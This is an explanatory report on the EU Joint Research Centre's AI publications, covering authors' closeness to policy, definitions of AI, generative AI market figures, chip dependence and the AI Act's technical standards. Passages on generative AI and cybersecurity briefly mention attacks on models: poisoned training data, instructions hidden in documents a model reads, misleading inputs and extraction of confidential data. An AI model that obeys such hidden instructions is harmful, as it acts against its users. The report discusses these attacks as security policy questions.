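# The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reports on artificial intelligence

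## What are the JRC's reports on AI, and who writes them?

The Joint Research Centre (JRC) is the science and knowledge service of the European Commission, the body that proposes European Union (EU) law and oversees its application. Since 2018 the JRC has published reports on artificial intelligence (AI). They cover how to define and measure AI, what makes an AI system trustworthy, which technical standards the EU's AI law needs, and how to classify the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. The JRC writes them mainly for officials, particularly those in the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CNECT). This department drafted the AI Act, the EU's law on AI, and houses the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models.

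The JRC is a directorate-general, on the same administrative level as DG CNECT, but it advises on laws and does not propose them. Its scientists work at sites in several EU countries, and much of the AI research comes from Seville in Spain and Ispra in Italy. In text accompanying Ballario, Calza and colleagues (2026), the JRC describes itself as the Commission's "in-house research centre" and a source of "independent, evidence-based science for policy". How well a report fits both descriptions depends a good deal on who wrote it.

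### Publication types and the disclaimer

The JRC publishes its work on AI in several forms. Science for Policy reports, such as *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Purificato, Bili and colleagues, 2025), are full-length studies for policymakers. Technical reports cover methods and data in more detail and are mainly for specialists. Briefs cover one subject in a few pages. The JRC also commissions and edits external studies, which outside experts write and which express those experts' own views. It used a pool of 15 such experts for part of its work on general-purpose models. JRC scientists also publish in academic journals, sometimes with officials from other departments.

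None of these texts has legal force. Purificato and colleagues' report carries a standard notice that its contents "do not necessarily reflect the position or opinion of the European Commission", and that the Commission is not responsible for how others use it. *Advancing AI adoption in EU public administrations*, a 2026 report by Tangi, Rodriguez Müller and colleagues, opens with the same notice. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a short 2024 brief by Soler Garrido, de Nigris and colleagues, carries a variant stating that the views are "purely those of the authors".

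The notice lets scientists publish findings that a policy department may dislike, and leaves the Commission free to ignore their advice. It also matters to companies, because following a JRC brief does not give a firm the legal presumption of compliance that comes from following a harmonised standard, even where the brief describes what the standard ought to contain. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that the Commission has assessed and cited in the EU's Official Journal. Readers cannot tell from the notice how close a text is to official thinking, because the JRC attaches much the same wording whether or not the officials who made the policy are among the authors.

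### From AI Watch to the Scientific AI Hub

The Joint Research Centre's AI programme took shape in 2018. That year, according to its own timeline, the JRC published a flagship report, *Artificial Intelligence: A European Perspective*, as a first treatment of the subject, and started HUMAINT, a project on the social impact of algorithms, especially fairness, diversity and transparency. The Commission's Coordinated Plan on AI, also from 2018, provided for AI Watch, a monitoring service that the JRC developed jointly with DG CNECT.

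AI Watch tracked research and industrial capacity, national policies, and the uptake and impact of AI across the EU. Its reports included estimates of AI investment, comparisons of national strategies and a survey of AI in the public sector, while the JRC's work on an operational definition of AI provided terms for this kind of measurement. The service ran until 2022. Its interactive dashboards are still online, but according to the JRC's *AI Watch* page, their data has not been updated since 2020. In March 2026 the JRC's AI website still had the heading "AI Watch" above a text about the service's successor, the Scientific AI Hub.

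The JRC launched that Hub in 2025. It brings together JRC teams' work on AI in science, healthcare and public administration, and on the technology's risks. According to the JRC's *About AI Watch* page, the Hub is also tasked with monitoring and evaluating AI models for strategic scientific research, in support of the Commission's 2025 strategy for AI in science.

The JRC launched the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency in 2023. Its staff give the Commission technical help in supervising very large online platforms and search engines under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. This work brings JRC scientists closer to enforcement than writing reports does.

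### The AI Act in outline

Much of the JRC's AI work since 2021 concerns the AI Act, whose obligations rise with the risk that a system poses. *The EU AI Act and cybersecurity* (Jugel, 2025) outlines four levels of risk. Spam filters and most other systems face no new rules; chatbots must disclose what they are; high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, must meet requirements including risk management and human oversight; and a few practices, such as social scoring, are illegal. Providers of general-purpose AI models have separate transparency duties, and those whose models pose systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models, must also manage that risk. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025, with enforcement of those duties from August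 2026. The AI Office is still hiring staff for this work, and in a recruitment call the European Commission (2026) expected about 40 openings for contract agents in 2027, subject to budget. The high-risk rules were to start in August 2026, or a year later for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover. In November 2025, the Commission proposed linking their start to the availability of harmonised standards and other support tools (ETUC, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2025). The EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the two dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

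### Authors from the policy departments

Most of the named authors are JRC scientists. Emilia Gómez and David Fernández Llorca, who work in Seville, are among the most frequent. Both contributed to the 2025 report on AI in research and to the JRC's 2026 history of EU policy on AI. Other authors are officials from the departments that write the policy, and some of them worked directly on the rules the reports discuss.

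In 2023, Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues published a JRC report on technical standards, *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan in support of the AI Act*. They compared the standards then under consideration by the European standards bodies with the requirements in the legal text, looked for gaps, and recommended ways to fill them. They describe the result as an "independent expert-based analysis". The JRC's catalogue lists eight authors without their affiliations. EconPapers, a research database, lists a JRC affiliation for the first five and none for the last three (Tatjana Evas, Antoine-Alexandre André and Salvatore Scalzo).

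A blank in a database is weak evidence, but the three people's professional profiles support the same conclusion. Evas is a legal and policy officer at DG CNECT. Lexxion's profile of Tatjana Evas describes her as a key member of the Commission's drafting and negotiating team for the AI Act, responsible for technical requirements and standardisation, among other things. Scalzo worked on the new legal framework in DG CNECT's AI unit, according to the Brussels School of Competition's page on Salvatore Scalzo. André closely followed the Act's drafting and negotiation, and the European Digital Innovation Hubs Network's page on Antoine-Alexandre André lists him as one of the AI Office's leads on AI standardisation.

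The officials responsible for the rules therefore helped to judge how well the planned standards served those rules. The report came out on 17 May 2023, the same month the Commission adopted its formal request for the standards. It may be fair to call the authors "independent" of the standards bodies and the companies that take part in them, but it is hard to call them independent of DG CNECT.

After the Act became law, Evas and André co-wrote *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* with five others. Gabriele Mazzini, who according to his European Angel Summit page designed and co-drafted the Commission's original proposal, wrote a paper with Fernández Llorca, Gómez and Sánchez on what terms such as "AI system" and "foundation model" meant during the negotiations.

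This closeness has advantages. JRC scientists can find out early which questions the drafters are struggling with, and an official who has helped to write a report is likely to use it. Few university groups have such access to officials. JRC reports can feed directly into policy. For example, SwissCore's *Role of AI in the scientific research method* describes the report by Purificato and colleagues as the scientific basis for the European Strategy for AI in Science. A brief co-written by policy officials also gives standards writers and companies an early idea of what the Commission is likely to accept, despite the brief's disclaimer.

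The drawback is that the writers can be too close to the policy they study, and André is again the best example. The OECD's profile of Antoine-Alexandre André names him as the primary staff drafter of two Commission plans from 2025: the AI Continent Action Plan, which sets out Europe's ambition to lead in AI, and the Apply AI Strategy, which promotes its adoption. He also co-wrote the report by Tangi and colleagues, which proposes a framework for public administrations under the Apply AI Strategy. Such a report can be very useful to a civil servant who has to carry out the strategy, but it is unlikely to include an argument that the strategy was a mistake.

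None of this makes a finding wrong. Outsiders can repeat the work when JRC authors publish a count or a method, so the authors' employer matters less there than when they judge the policy as a whole. That judgment depends mostly on which questions and comparisons they choose.

### The April 2026 brief and its critics

*Unpacking the path to trust and excellence*, a short history of EU policy on AI by Rodriguez Müller, André and colleagues, gave such a verdict on 9 April 2026, the first anniversary of the AI Continent Action Plan. EconPapers lists a JRC affiliation for seven of the brief's nine authors. The other two are André and Laura Jugel, a legal and policy officer at the AI Office. The group includes the main drafter of the action plan.

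Rodriguez Müller and colleagues divide the history of the EU's approach to AI into three phases, exploration, transition and maturation, and conclude that the approach has now reached a "consolidated status". The Joint Research Centre's explainer *What is the role of science in the EU AI policy approach?* (2026), published the same day, dates the phases. From 2018 to 2020 the Commission gathered expert advice, published ethics guidelines and set out its options in a White Paper. From 2021 to 2023 it turned those principles into legal requirements through the proposal for the AI Act and the negotiations that followed. The third phase, 2024 and 2025, includes the Act's entry into force, the new AI Office and the plans for investment and adoption.

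Throughout, they explain policy as a balance between fostering excellence (building up research, industry and the use of AI) and ensuring trust (protecting people's safety and rights). Both terms come from the Commission, whose 2020 White Paper is subtitled "a European approach to excellence and trust". A history that uses the policy's own categories can show how the parts were meant to fit together, but it offers no independent way to judge whether they do. The phase names are similarly slanted, since "maturation" implies that the policy grew towards a finished form. When the brief appeared, the Commission had already been trying for almost five months to delay the high-risk rules, a central part of the Act. The explainer's timeline also omits the AI Liability Directive, a 2022 proposal on compensation for harm. The JRC had contributed research to the proposal, which the Commission later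 withdrew.

The law firm King & Spalding made a similar complaint three weeks later in *Reading Between the Lines* (2026). Its lawyers found little self-criticism or comparison with other jurisdictions in either the brief or the report on public administrations. They noted that the brief names three challenges (the gap between legislation and practice, difficulties of scale, and geopolitical tension) but treats each as a matter of fine-tuning. The brief also concedes that "only implementation can answer empirical questions", including how the burden of compliance falls on firms of different sizes, and the lawyers called this "legislating by hypothesis".

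King & Spalding has a commercial interest here. It wrote for AI companies outside the EU, which the Act regulates, and advised them to engage early with the regulators, which is work that law firms sell. The charge of legislating by hypothesis would also apply to any new law, because no legislature can observe a law's effects before passing it, and the concession is what one would expect from a careful evaluator. The firm's points about implementation are stronger. The harmonised standards were late, and the Commission had missed its February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk. Those facts are difficult to reconcile with a "consolidated" approach.

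The JRC also makes large claims about its own part in this history. In the explainer, it calls scientific research the "backbone" of the EU's work on AI and says its scientists contributed expertise at some of the most critical stages of the AI Act negotiations. On the front page of its AI website, it says its scientific input "helped to make" the Act "possible". The JRC is praising its own work here, and these statements are too general to confirm or refute. In its timeline, it makes the more specific claim that it played an "instrumental role" in informing the Act's terminology and its classification of risks. Readers can test this claim by comparing the definitions in the JRC's reports with those in the law.

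## How do the reports define AI and measure Europe's place in it?

The Joint Research Centre (JRC) first defined AI so that AI Watch's researchers could decide which companies, papers and patents to count. *AI WATCH. Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020) set out their approach, and a second edition revised it in October 2021. Comparing both editions with the AI Act's definition of an AI system is also a way to test the JRC's claim that it informed the Act's terminology.

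### A definition for counting

The researchers started from the definition adopted by the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, a panel that advised the Commission. It broadly describes AI as systems that people design to pursue a complex goal by perceiving their surroundings through data, interpreting those data and choosing an action. This description is too abstract to search for in a patent database, so the researchers looked for more concrete terms. They compared 55 documents from policy, research and industry, and collected definitions of AI dating from 1955 to 2019. They also used language-processing software to find the vocabulary typical of the field in a large body of AI literature.

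The researchers produced a taxonomy of AI and a list of keywords. The taxonomy divides AI into core domains (reasoning, planning, learning, communication and perception) and topics that cut across them, such as applications, ethics and philosophy. The keywords characterise each domain, and AI Watch could use them to identify relevant papers, patents and firms. The researchers expected the list to catch AI in neighbouring fields too, including robotics and neuroscience, and designed the method to be revised regularly.

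Errors do less harm in a definition used for counting than in a legal one. If a search wrongly includes a few hundred papers among 100,000, the totals barely change, whereas a company that a regulator wrongly treats as an AI provider could face a fine. The two kinds of definition also cover different things. A philosophy paper on machine ethics is AI activity under the JRC's definition, but it contains no system for a regulator to inspect. A keyword search might miss a firm that screens job applicants with machine learning but describes itself only as a recruitment platform, though its system could still be high-risk under the AI Act.

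The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act defined an AI system as software that was developed with one or more techniques listed in an annex and could generate outputs such as content, predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans had defined. The annex listed machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and statistical methods including search and optimisation. Read literally, this definition covered much ordinary software. The legislators dropped the annex, and the final text defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. This wording closely follows the 2023 revision of the definition used by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

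Little of the JRC's operational definition is visible in either version. Like the JRC, the proposal relied on a list, but it listed techniques, while the JRC's taxonomy mainly covers abilities and research fields. The clearest borrowing was by the JRC, whose *AI Watch. Defining Artificial Intelligence 2.0* added the proposal's legal definition to its review and explained that an operational one was still needed to mark the boundaries of the field. JRC scientists may have influenced the drafters in meetings or in comments on drafts, but on the definition of AI, the texts give little support to the JRC's claim of an "instrumental role".

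The second edition also describes other ways of classifying AI, for example by family of algorithms or by the cognitive abilities it reproduces. JRC researchers have classified AI by cognitive abilities to study its effect on jobs.

AI Watch also published two broader measures of Europe's performance. The AI Watch Index groups indicators under policy-relevant dimensions such as industry, research and society. The other measure estimates investment in AI. JRC economists treated AI as a general-purpose technology, which brings benefits only when organisations also spend on things like skills and data, so they included that spending in the total. This is reasonable, but it makes the total larger than a count of research budgets or venture capital would be, so it isn't comparable with narrower estimates for the US or China.

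### The Generative AI Outlook Report

The JRC's broadest study of AI so far is the *Generative AI Outlook Report* by Abendroth Dias, Arias Cabarcos and colleagues (2025). It covers AI that produces new content, such as text, images or code. Four editors, Elena Navajas Cawood, Michele Vespe, Alexander Kotsev and René van Bavel, assembled the work of more than 70 authors, and officials from 12 Commission departments commented. The report starts with chapters on technology, the economy, society and EU law, then looks more closely at healthcare, education, science, cybersecurity and the public sector. The editors say they used GPT@JRC, an in-house platform for language models, to help merge the contributions and make the style consistent.

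The report describes itself as a guide for policymakers and does not claim to be a "definitive research analysis". Its quality is uneven, as one might expect with so many authors. The pages on cybersecurity cite dozens of technical papers, while a passage on AI reasoning relies on a company's press release about its "AI Stem Cell" product. Another passage says large models have hundreds of trillions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), but the largest models then available for download had fewer than two trillion.

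Almost 10% of generative AI research, innovation and business activity in the EU relates to healthcare, more than to any other sector. The share is just over 3% for the creative industries, 1.7% for mobility, 1.6% for electronics and 1.1% for retail. The JRC calculated these shares by searching for papers, patents and business descriptions that contain both generative AI terms and terms typical of the sector. The shares therefore indicate where people research and market the technology, but do not measure how many hospitals use it or whether patients benefit. The JRC expects earlier diagnosis and more personalised care, but also warns of biased data and of clinicians losing skills.

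In the other sectors, they also pair each benefit with a risk. Generative AI could give students personal tutoring or lead them to rely on it instead of learning, and the authors ask for more research on whether it improves teaching at all. Scientists could work faster, though the tools might reinforce dominant views. In the creative industries, the concerns are copyright and models that recycle existing styles. Security teams could detect threats sooner, but attackers could poison a model's training data or hide instructions in the documents it reads.

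Eurostat data for 2024 show that 41% of large EU enterprises used some form of AI, compared with about 21% of medium-sized and 11% of small ones. The JRC examined 176 case studies of small and medium-sized firms that had received help from EU-supported innovation hubs. Only a few were adopting generative AI, and these generally already had good data management and skilled staff. This suggests that subsidising AI tools would do little for firms that lack both, although firms that sought out a hub may not be typical.

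For the labour market, Abendroth Dias and colleagues draw on a JRC method that links AI research to more than 100 occupations. Researchers estimate how much AI research concerns each cognitive ability, identify which tasks need that ability, and determine how important those tasks are in each occupation. Software developers, teachers and office clerks are among the most exposed. Cleaners and waiters are among the least exposed because there has been relatively little AI research on physical movement. The resulting exposure score ranks occupations against one another, but does not predict how many jobs will disappear or whether AI will help the people who hold them.

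The report's main recommendations are to fund start-ups, train workers, remove barriers within the single market, develop common methods for evaluating models and prioritise open-source ones. Most of this was already Commission policy in the AI Continent Action Plan, and the commissioner for research writes in her foreword that the report provides evidence to help achieve the plan's goal. The report also suggests that the EU assess its liability rules and possibly rethink them, because AI agents can act without instructions at every step. This fits less well with Commission policy, since the Commission had announced four months earlier that it would withdraw its proposal for an AI Liability Directive.

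### What the 7% figure measures

The Outlook Report's headline figure places the EU third in generative AI with 7%, behind China (60%) and the US (12%, or 11% in the accompanying chart). The European Commission's *How is generative AI impacting our economy, society and policy?*, a summary for a general audience, describes these as shares of "global generative AI activities", but the report itself describes them as shares of players, meaning organisations that conduct research, innovate or do business related to generative AI. The JRC found more than 72,000 players and more than 149,000 activities, which it defines as publications, patent filings, and business or investment activities.

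The difference matters because most of the activities are patents. The JRC counts more than 120,000 patents by 2024 and attributes 80% of priority filings, the first application for each invention, to China. If those totals are comparable, Chinese patents alone make up about 64% of all activities, more than the 60% that the Commission's summary gives as China's total share. The summary makes a similar error about jobs. In the JRC's study, teachers were more exposed to AI than 90% of workers, but the summary gives the figure as 90% of other occupations.

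The data come from DGTES, a JRC database of the digital economy. The JRC had applied the underlying approach to AI and photonics before extending it to the whole digital ecosystem (Calza, Dalla Benetta and colleagues, 2022, *Methodology and overview*). JRC staff compiled a dictionary of keywords and used it to search collections of patents, players and activities, according to the JRC's notes on the keyword list. In *DGTES database 2022*, De Prato, Calza and Carenini (2026) describe the result as a record of who took part in which activity, where and when, with the links between them.

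A share of players gives every organisation the same weight, so OpenAI counts as much as a university department with one paper or a company with one patent. Countries where many organisations file patents therefore rank high, whatever the patents are worth. The report partly acknowledges this problem, noting that patent quality matters because China files so many, and that the US remains the centre of commercial innovation despite its smaller share of players. The count also covers 2009 to 2024, so it includes many years before ChatGPT was released.

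Europe's position changes considerably with the measure. The EU produced 21% of the world's research papers on generative AI, second only to China, but only 2% of patent filings. Paper and patent counts don't measure how capable a country's models are. Computing power is a better guide, though still an indirect one, and the Outlook Report includes figures on it from the research group Epoch AI. In a list of the 500 largest AI supercomputers, China had slightly more than 200, the US 134 and the EU around 50, but the US led by a wide margin in performance. A single American machine, xAI's Colossus, had up to 200,000 AI chips, compared with 122,000 in the whole of the EU.

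Consumer use is another check on Europe's place in AI. Between April 2024 and March 2025, the five leading general chatbots had 82% of the EU market in apps and about 92% on websites. ChatGPT had 72% of the leading five's share in both cases, or roughly 59% of the whole app market and 66% of the website market. France's Mistral had some success at home but was not in the top five in either market. These figures cover only the consumer market, so they miss European firms that sell mainly to businesses.

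The JRC also found that investors outside the EU control 12% of the EU's generative AI players, with control defined as holding more than half of a firm's shares. American owners account for almost half of that group. The measure excludes minority stakes. It also excludes a start-up's dependence on an American company for its model or cloud computing, which can matter more than share ownership.

Several of the report's findings are now out of date. It names GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 among the leading American models and lists GPT-5 as expected later in 2025, but OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6. Its timeline of news coverage includes doubts from October 2024 about whether language models could reason mathematically, but AI systems have since proved conjectures that had been open for decades. Agents were an emerging trend in 2025 and now carry out large programming projects. The job scores leave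 agents out, so they probably understate the exposure of software developers in particular. The finding on computing power is less dated because it concerns a gap that takes years to close.

### Semiconductors and critical technologies

Closing that gap would require advanced chips, which the EU buys almost entirely from abroad. JRC economists have studied this dependence in a separate series of reports. In one of them, *Semiconductors in the EU*, Cerutti and Nardo (2023) mapped the supply chain and looked for its weak points. According to the JRC's summary, nearly 80% of input suppliers in the EU value chain are foreign, and a complete list of dependencies is difficult to draw up. Like the count of AI players, this percentage gives every entry equal weight, although losing a supplier of standard parts is an inconvenience and losing the only source of a specialised chemical can stop a factory.

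In *EU's strengths and weaknesses in the global semiconductor sector*, Bonnet, Ciani and colleagues (2025) extended the work to trade, manufacturing equipment and the chip market, with particular attention to carmakers, which drive much of the EU's demand for chips. The researchers describe the EU as a long-standing and significant player whose dependencies could harm its future competitiveness.

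The economist Daniel Gros was more sceptical. In *The (global) supply chain of Chips, Chips in the European supply chain*, he pointed out that the global chip market was only about 0.5% of world GDP, a share that had not risen in 20 years. He concluded that chips were not a growth industry, despite their perceived strategic importance. The JRC deserves credit for publishing this, since the EU was spending heavily on the opposite assumption, but the AI boom has made his conclusion out of date. The European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026) proposal cites global revenues of $701 billion for 2025 and a forecast of more than $1 trillion for 2026. The 2026 figure would be about 0.8% of world output, which is roughly $120 trillion.

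The proposal, dated 3 June 2026, would replace the EU's first Chips Act, a 2023 law to expand chip production and prepare for shortages. Its diagnosis is close to the JRC's. The Commission states that the EU produces less than 10% of the world's semiconductors and depends almost entirely on the US and Asia for the most advanced ones, including AI chips. This similarity is weak evidence that the JRC influenced the proposal, because industry groups and the 2024 Draghi report on European competitiveness had made the same case. The Commission cites the market research firm IDC, not the JRC, for the 10% figure. "Produces" is also a loose description, because IDC counted the revenues of companies headquartered in the EU, across a value chain that includes equipment and design. A foreign-owned factory in Germany would therefore add nothing to Europe's share.

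JRC researchers De Prato, Calza and colleagues also applied DGTES to other critical technologies, tracking investment from 2009 to 2023, including EU funds and venture capital. They found substantial EU investment in cloud computing, AI, 5G and robotics. The JRC uses its newer *Digital Sovereignty Metrics* to monitor Europe's dependencies in fields such as AI and quantum technology, along with its "indispensability", meaning the areas where others depend on Europe. Including indispensability is useful because a country's bargaining power depends on both.

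### Adoption as the goal

Most of this research starts from a concern that Europe is falling behind, and that shapes what is measured. Patents, start-ups and investment all indicate how much AI a region produces. The Outlook Report discusses bias, children's rights and energy use at length, but presents even ethics as a selling point in its advice on competitiveness. It offers no data to support its suggestion that a reputation for trustworthy AI will attract customers and investors.

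The JRC's studies of government also tend to measure adoption rather than results. In 2024, Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen and Luca Tangi published a survey that, according to AI Watch, covered 574 public managers in seven EU countries. Managers reported wide use of AI in services and internal operations, but little in policymaking. Technical capacity, leadership, in-house expertise and an innovative culture were all associated with higher adoption. The survey measured adoption as managers perceived it, which is a sensible way to find out what helps a project get started. It cannot show whether services improved, and a ministry that rejected a poor system would score lower.

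By June 2026 the Joint Research Centre (JRC) was less concerned with getting officials to use AI, because many already did. Its *GenAI in EU public administrations* (2026) draws on 31 interviews across eight administrations. Civil servants often used commercial tools outside official channels to draft emails and summarise documents. They valued the time saved, but worried about becoming too dependent on the tools, losing skills and not knowing what the rules allowed. Using tools outside official channels also puts confidential data at risk.

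The researchers recommend secure shared infrastructure, training, oversight bodies and structured pilots, which would address these problems. They also propose a model with four stages of use: exploratory, operational, transformational and reflective. Each stage is a way of getting value from generative AI, from basic awareness to a carefully governed extension of what civil servants can do. The model has no obvious place for an administration that tested a tool thoroughly and decided against it.

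## What do the reports say trustworthy AI requires, and did the standards follow?

The JRC has studied what makes an AI system safe enough to rely on. Much of this work concerns technical standards, because the AI Act leaves most of the detail to them. For example, Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but specifies no figures or tests.

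### How standards complete the law

Since 1985, EU legislators have set "essential requirements" in product laws and left standards bodies to work out how to meet them. For the AI Act, the Commission gave this task to two private associations, the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardisation (CENELEC). In 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, whose experts come from national standards bodies.

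Companies can prove compliance without following a harmonised standard, but they have good reasons to follow one. The European Commission explains that following a standard creates a presumption of conformity, so public authorities must prove that a system breaks the rules. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, add that providers of certain high-risk systems can avoid an outside assessment if they apply harmonised standards. Advice that changes a standard can therefore affect a company almost as much as a change in the law.

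CEN and CENELEC often adopt international standards instead of writing their own. According to Gornet and Maxwell, almost 33% of CEN's publications come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and 73% of CENELEC's come from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The JRC spent several years examining whether the two bodies' AI standards would suit the Act.

### From robustness to a work plan

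Hamon, Junklewitz and Sanchez published *Robustness and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence* in 2020, the year before the Commission proposed the Act. They described how small changes to an input can make a machine-learning model fail, and why people often struggle to explain a model's output. They recommended robustness tests suited to the setting where a system is used, models designed from the start to be explainable, and assessments of AI's effects on society, based on the data protection impact assessments in EU privacy law.

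Robustness became a requirement of the Act. The JRC had suggested an impact assessment, but the Commission, its parent institution, left it out of its proposal. Years after the JRC's suggestion, the European Parliament added a similar fundamental rights impact assessment, which, according to Gornet and Maxwell, also drew on data protection law.

In *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), Junklewitz, Hamon and colleagues interpreted the Act's cybersecurity requirement. They argued that the Act applies to whole AI systems, so a provider should assess the security risks of the system and combine ordinary security controls with ones specific to AI. Securing the whole system matters because no known defence fully protects a machine-learning model. Attackers can tamper with its training data, craft inputs that mislead it or extract confidential information from it. A provider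 can limit the damage, for instance by restricting what the rest of the system does with the model's output. The researchers also warned that some AI techniques may not be ready for high-risk uses unless other parts of the system make up for their weaknesses.

Meanwhile, AI Watch surveyed existing standards. In 2021 Nativi and de Nigris matched standards from international bodies to the requirements in the Commission's proposal. A 2023 update covered standards from IEEE, an association of engineers, in more detail.

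Soler Garrido and colleagues compared the standards with the legal text more systematically in their 2023 analysis of JTC 21's work plan. Where they found a gap, they checked whether JTC 21 already planned a European standard to fill it.

They found that the international standards only partly covered the requirements, but that JTC 21 already planned to address many of the gaps. The JRC's 2024 brief cites their analysis for two gaps, in risk management and data quality. International work in both areas tended to focus on protecting the objectives of the organisation using AI, and gave too little attention to the risks that a particular system poses to people.

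The analysis was too optimistic about the plans. A committee that plans a standard has noticed a gap, but its members still have to agree on how to fill it. By the following year, according to the brief, disagreements over new standards and their scope were causing delays.

### The objection to international standards

The brief, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, appeared in October 2024 and covers ten areas. International standards match the Act more closely in some areas than in others, and the gap is widest on risk management. On transparency, a planned ISO/IEC list of the information that providers should disclose could be a "solid foundation". On cybersecurity, the ISO/IEC 27000 family helps to protect the computers and networks an AI system runs on, but attacks such as data poisoning need new requirements.

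ISO's general standard on risk management, ISO 31000, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and ISO/IEC guidance applies this approach to AI. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of harm, and this difference can reverse a decision.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and the software marks down people who took time off to raise children. A manager concerned with the company's objectives would consider lawsuits, lost customers and bad publicity. If rejected applicants never learn why, those risks are small, and the manager might reasonably accept them. Under the Act, the harm to the applicants counts even if it costs the company nothing.

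The JRC wants a standard that would require companies to identify foreseeable risks, act on them and keep documented evidence. Companies would also have to test whether their measures work, using suitable metrics and thresholds. The standard would not need to prescribe a fix for every system, which would be impossible across products as different as recruitment software and medical devices.

ISO/IEC 42001, the main international standard for managing AI within an organisation, also requires organisations to assess how their systems affect individuals and society, and the brief says that European standards could reuse some of its clauses. However, the standard applies to an organisation's management system, and a well-run company can still sell a discriminatory product, so the JRC's objection is sound on this point.

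### What benchmarks can prove

Requiring metrics and thresholds helps only if the tests behind them are good. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the JRC reviewed about 110 studies on the flaws of benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that developers use to score and compare AI models.

Some of the flaws are technical. Test questions can leak into a model's training data, so that a high score reflects memory instead of ability. Poor documentation makes results hard to check, and small differences in score may be noise. Others concern what a test measures. A benchmark may claim to measure something as broad as reasoning or fairness while covering only a small part of it. Most benchmarks test text-based models once and in isolation, although people use AI repeatedly and with other software. Developers also have a commercial interest in high scores,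 which encourages them to tune their models to the test.

A good score on a public benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a particular product complies with the law. A model that passes a medical licensing exam may still give dangerous advice to a nurse who enters incomplete notes. The provider would need to test the product on new data from the setting where people will use it, and explain why the chosen metric reflects the relevant harm.

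Eriksson and colleagues selected studies that discuss the shortcomings of benchmarks, so their review can show how benchmarks go wrong but not how often. Much of the research also concerns general-purpose models, whereas the standards for high-risk systems apply to products with a defined use, which are usually easier to test.

### Comparing the advice with the request

In June 2025, eight months after the brief, the Commission replaced its 2023 request to CEN and CENELEC with a new one. The brief lists six general qualities the standards should have, and the new request has a counterpart to each.

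| Quality | JRC brief (2024) | Commission request (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Give priority to risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights | Help to eliminate or minimise those risks |
| Object | Cover AI products from conception to use | Focus mainly on the hazards of high-risk systems, with risk management throughout their life |
| Precision | Set clear requirements that assessors can verify; guidance alone is not enough | Include objectively verifiable criteria and testing methods where applicable |
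| Scope | Apply across sectors, with additions for particular sectors or systems where necessary | Apply across sectors, with specifications for particular sectors or uses allowed |
| State of the art | Take full account of modern techniques, including generative AI | Reflect accepted good practice, which need not include experimental research |
| Coherence | Put the core requirements in a few standards that refer to others for detail | Form one system, and avoid long chains of references |

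The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) also allows CEN and CENELEC to base harmonised standards on ISO or IEC texts only where these are compatible with the Act's purpose and approach, including its definitions and objectives. This condition puts the JRC's central objection into legal form. The request also guards against one of the flaws identified in the benchmark review by defining accuracy as a system's ability to perform the task it was designed for, with statistical accuracy as only one possible measure.

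The similarities are still weak evidence that the JRC influenced the request. The JRC based its six qualities partly on the 2023 request, and the 2025 version kept the same scope while updating the requirements to fit the final Act. DG CNECT officials also co-wrote the brief. The JRC was not alone in doubting international standards. Gornet and Maxwell note that ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting, had warned in 2021 that such standards might not reflect European values.

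### The drafts and the delay

In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, the European Commission said that about a dozen officials from DG CNECT and the JRC had reviewed all the draft standards a year earlier. They found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together. The brief had recommended precision and coherence four months before the review, so JTC 21 had apparently not yet acted on that advice, perhaps for lack of time.

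The committee did move away from international standards. ETUC, the European Trade Union Confederation, reported in September 2024 that JTC 21 had declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and IEC. The brief appeared a month later, so it cannot have caused the decision, though the 2023 analysis may have contributed. The Commission also ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for the Act's requirement on quality management, because its concept of risk and overall objective were different. JTC 21 wrote a European standard on the subject, EN 18286.

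The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, follows the JRC's advice most closely. Its scope, published by the German standards body DIN in *AI Risk Management*, directly addresses the JRC's main objection by stating that the standard is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations".

But the standards are late. The brief called it "crucial" that they appear well before August 2026. CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025, and then a new one at the end of August 2025, which the Commission had set only ten weeks in advance. In October 2025 they decided to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the end of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

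The first standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, only one of the ten areas in the Commission's request. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A company that follows it can now claim a presumption of conformity for quality management, but not for data quality, human oversight or cybersecurity.

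The other requested standards were still in development as of 21 October 2026, according to an update of the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025). The drafts on risk management and logging had gone out for comment in May. JTC 21 has finished a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, according to a list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, although Gornet and Maxwell had noted that the Commission did not request one on that subject.

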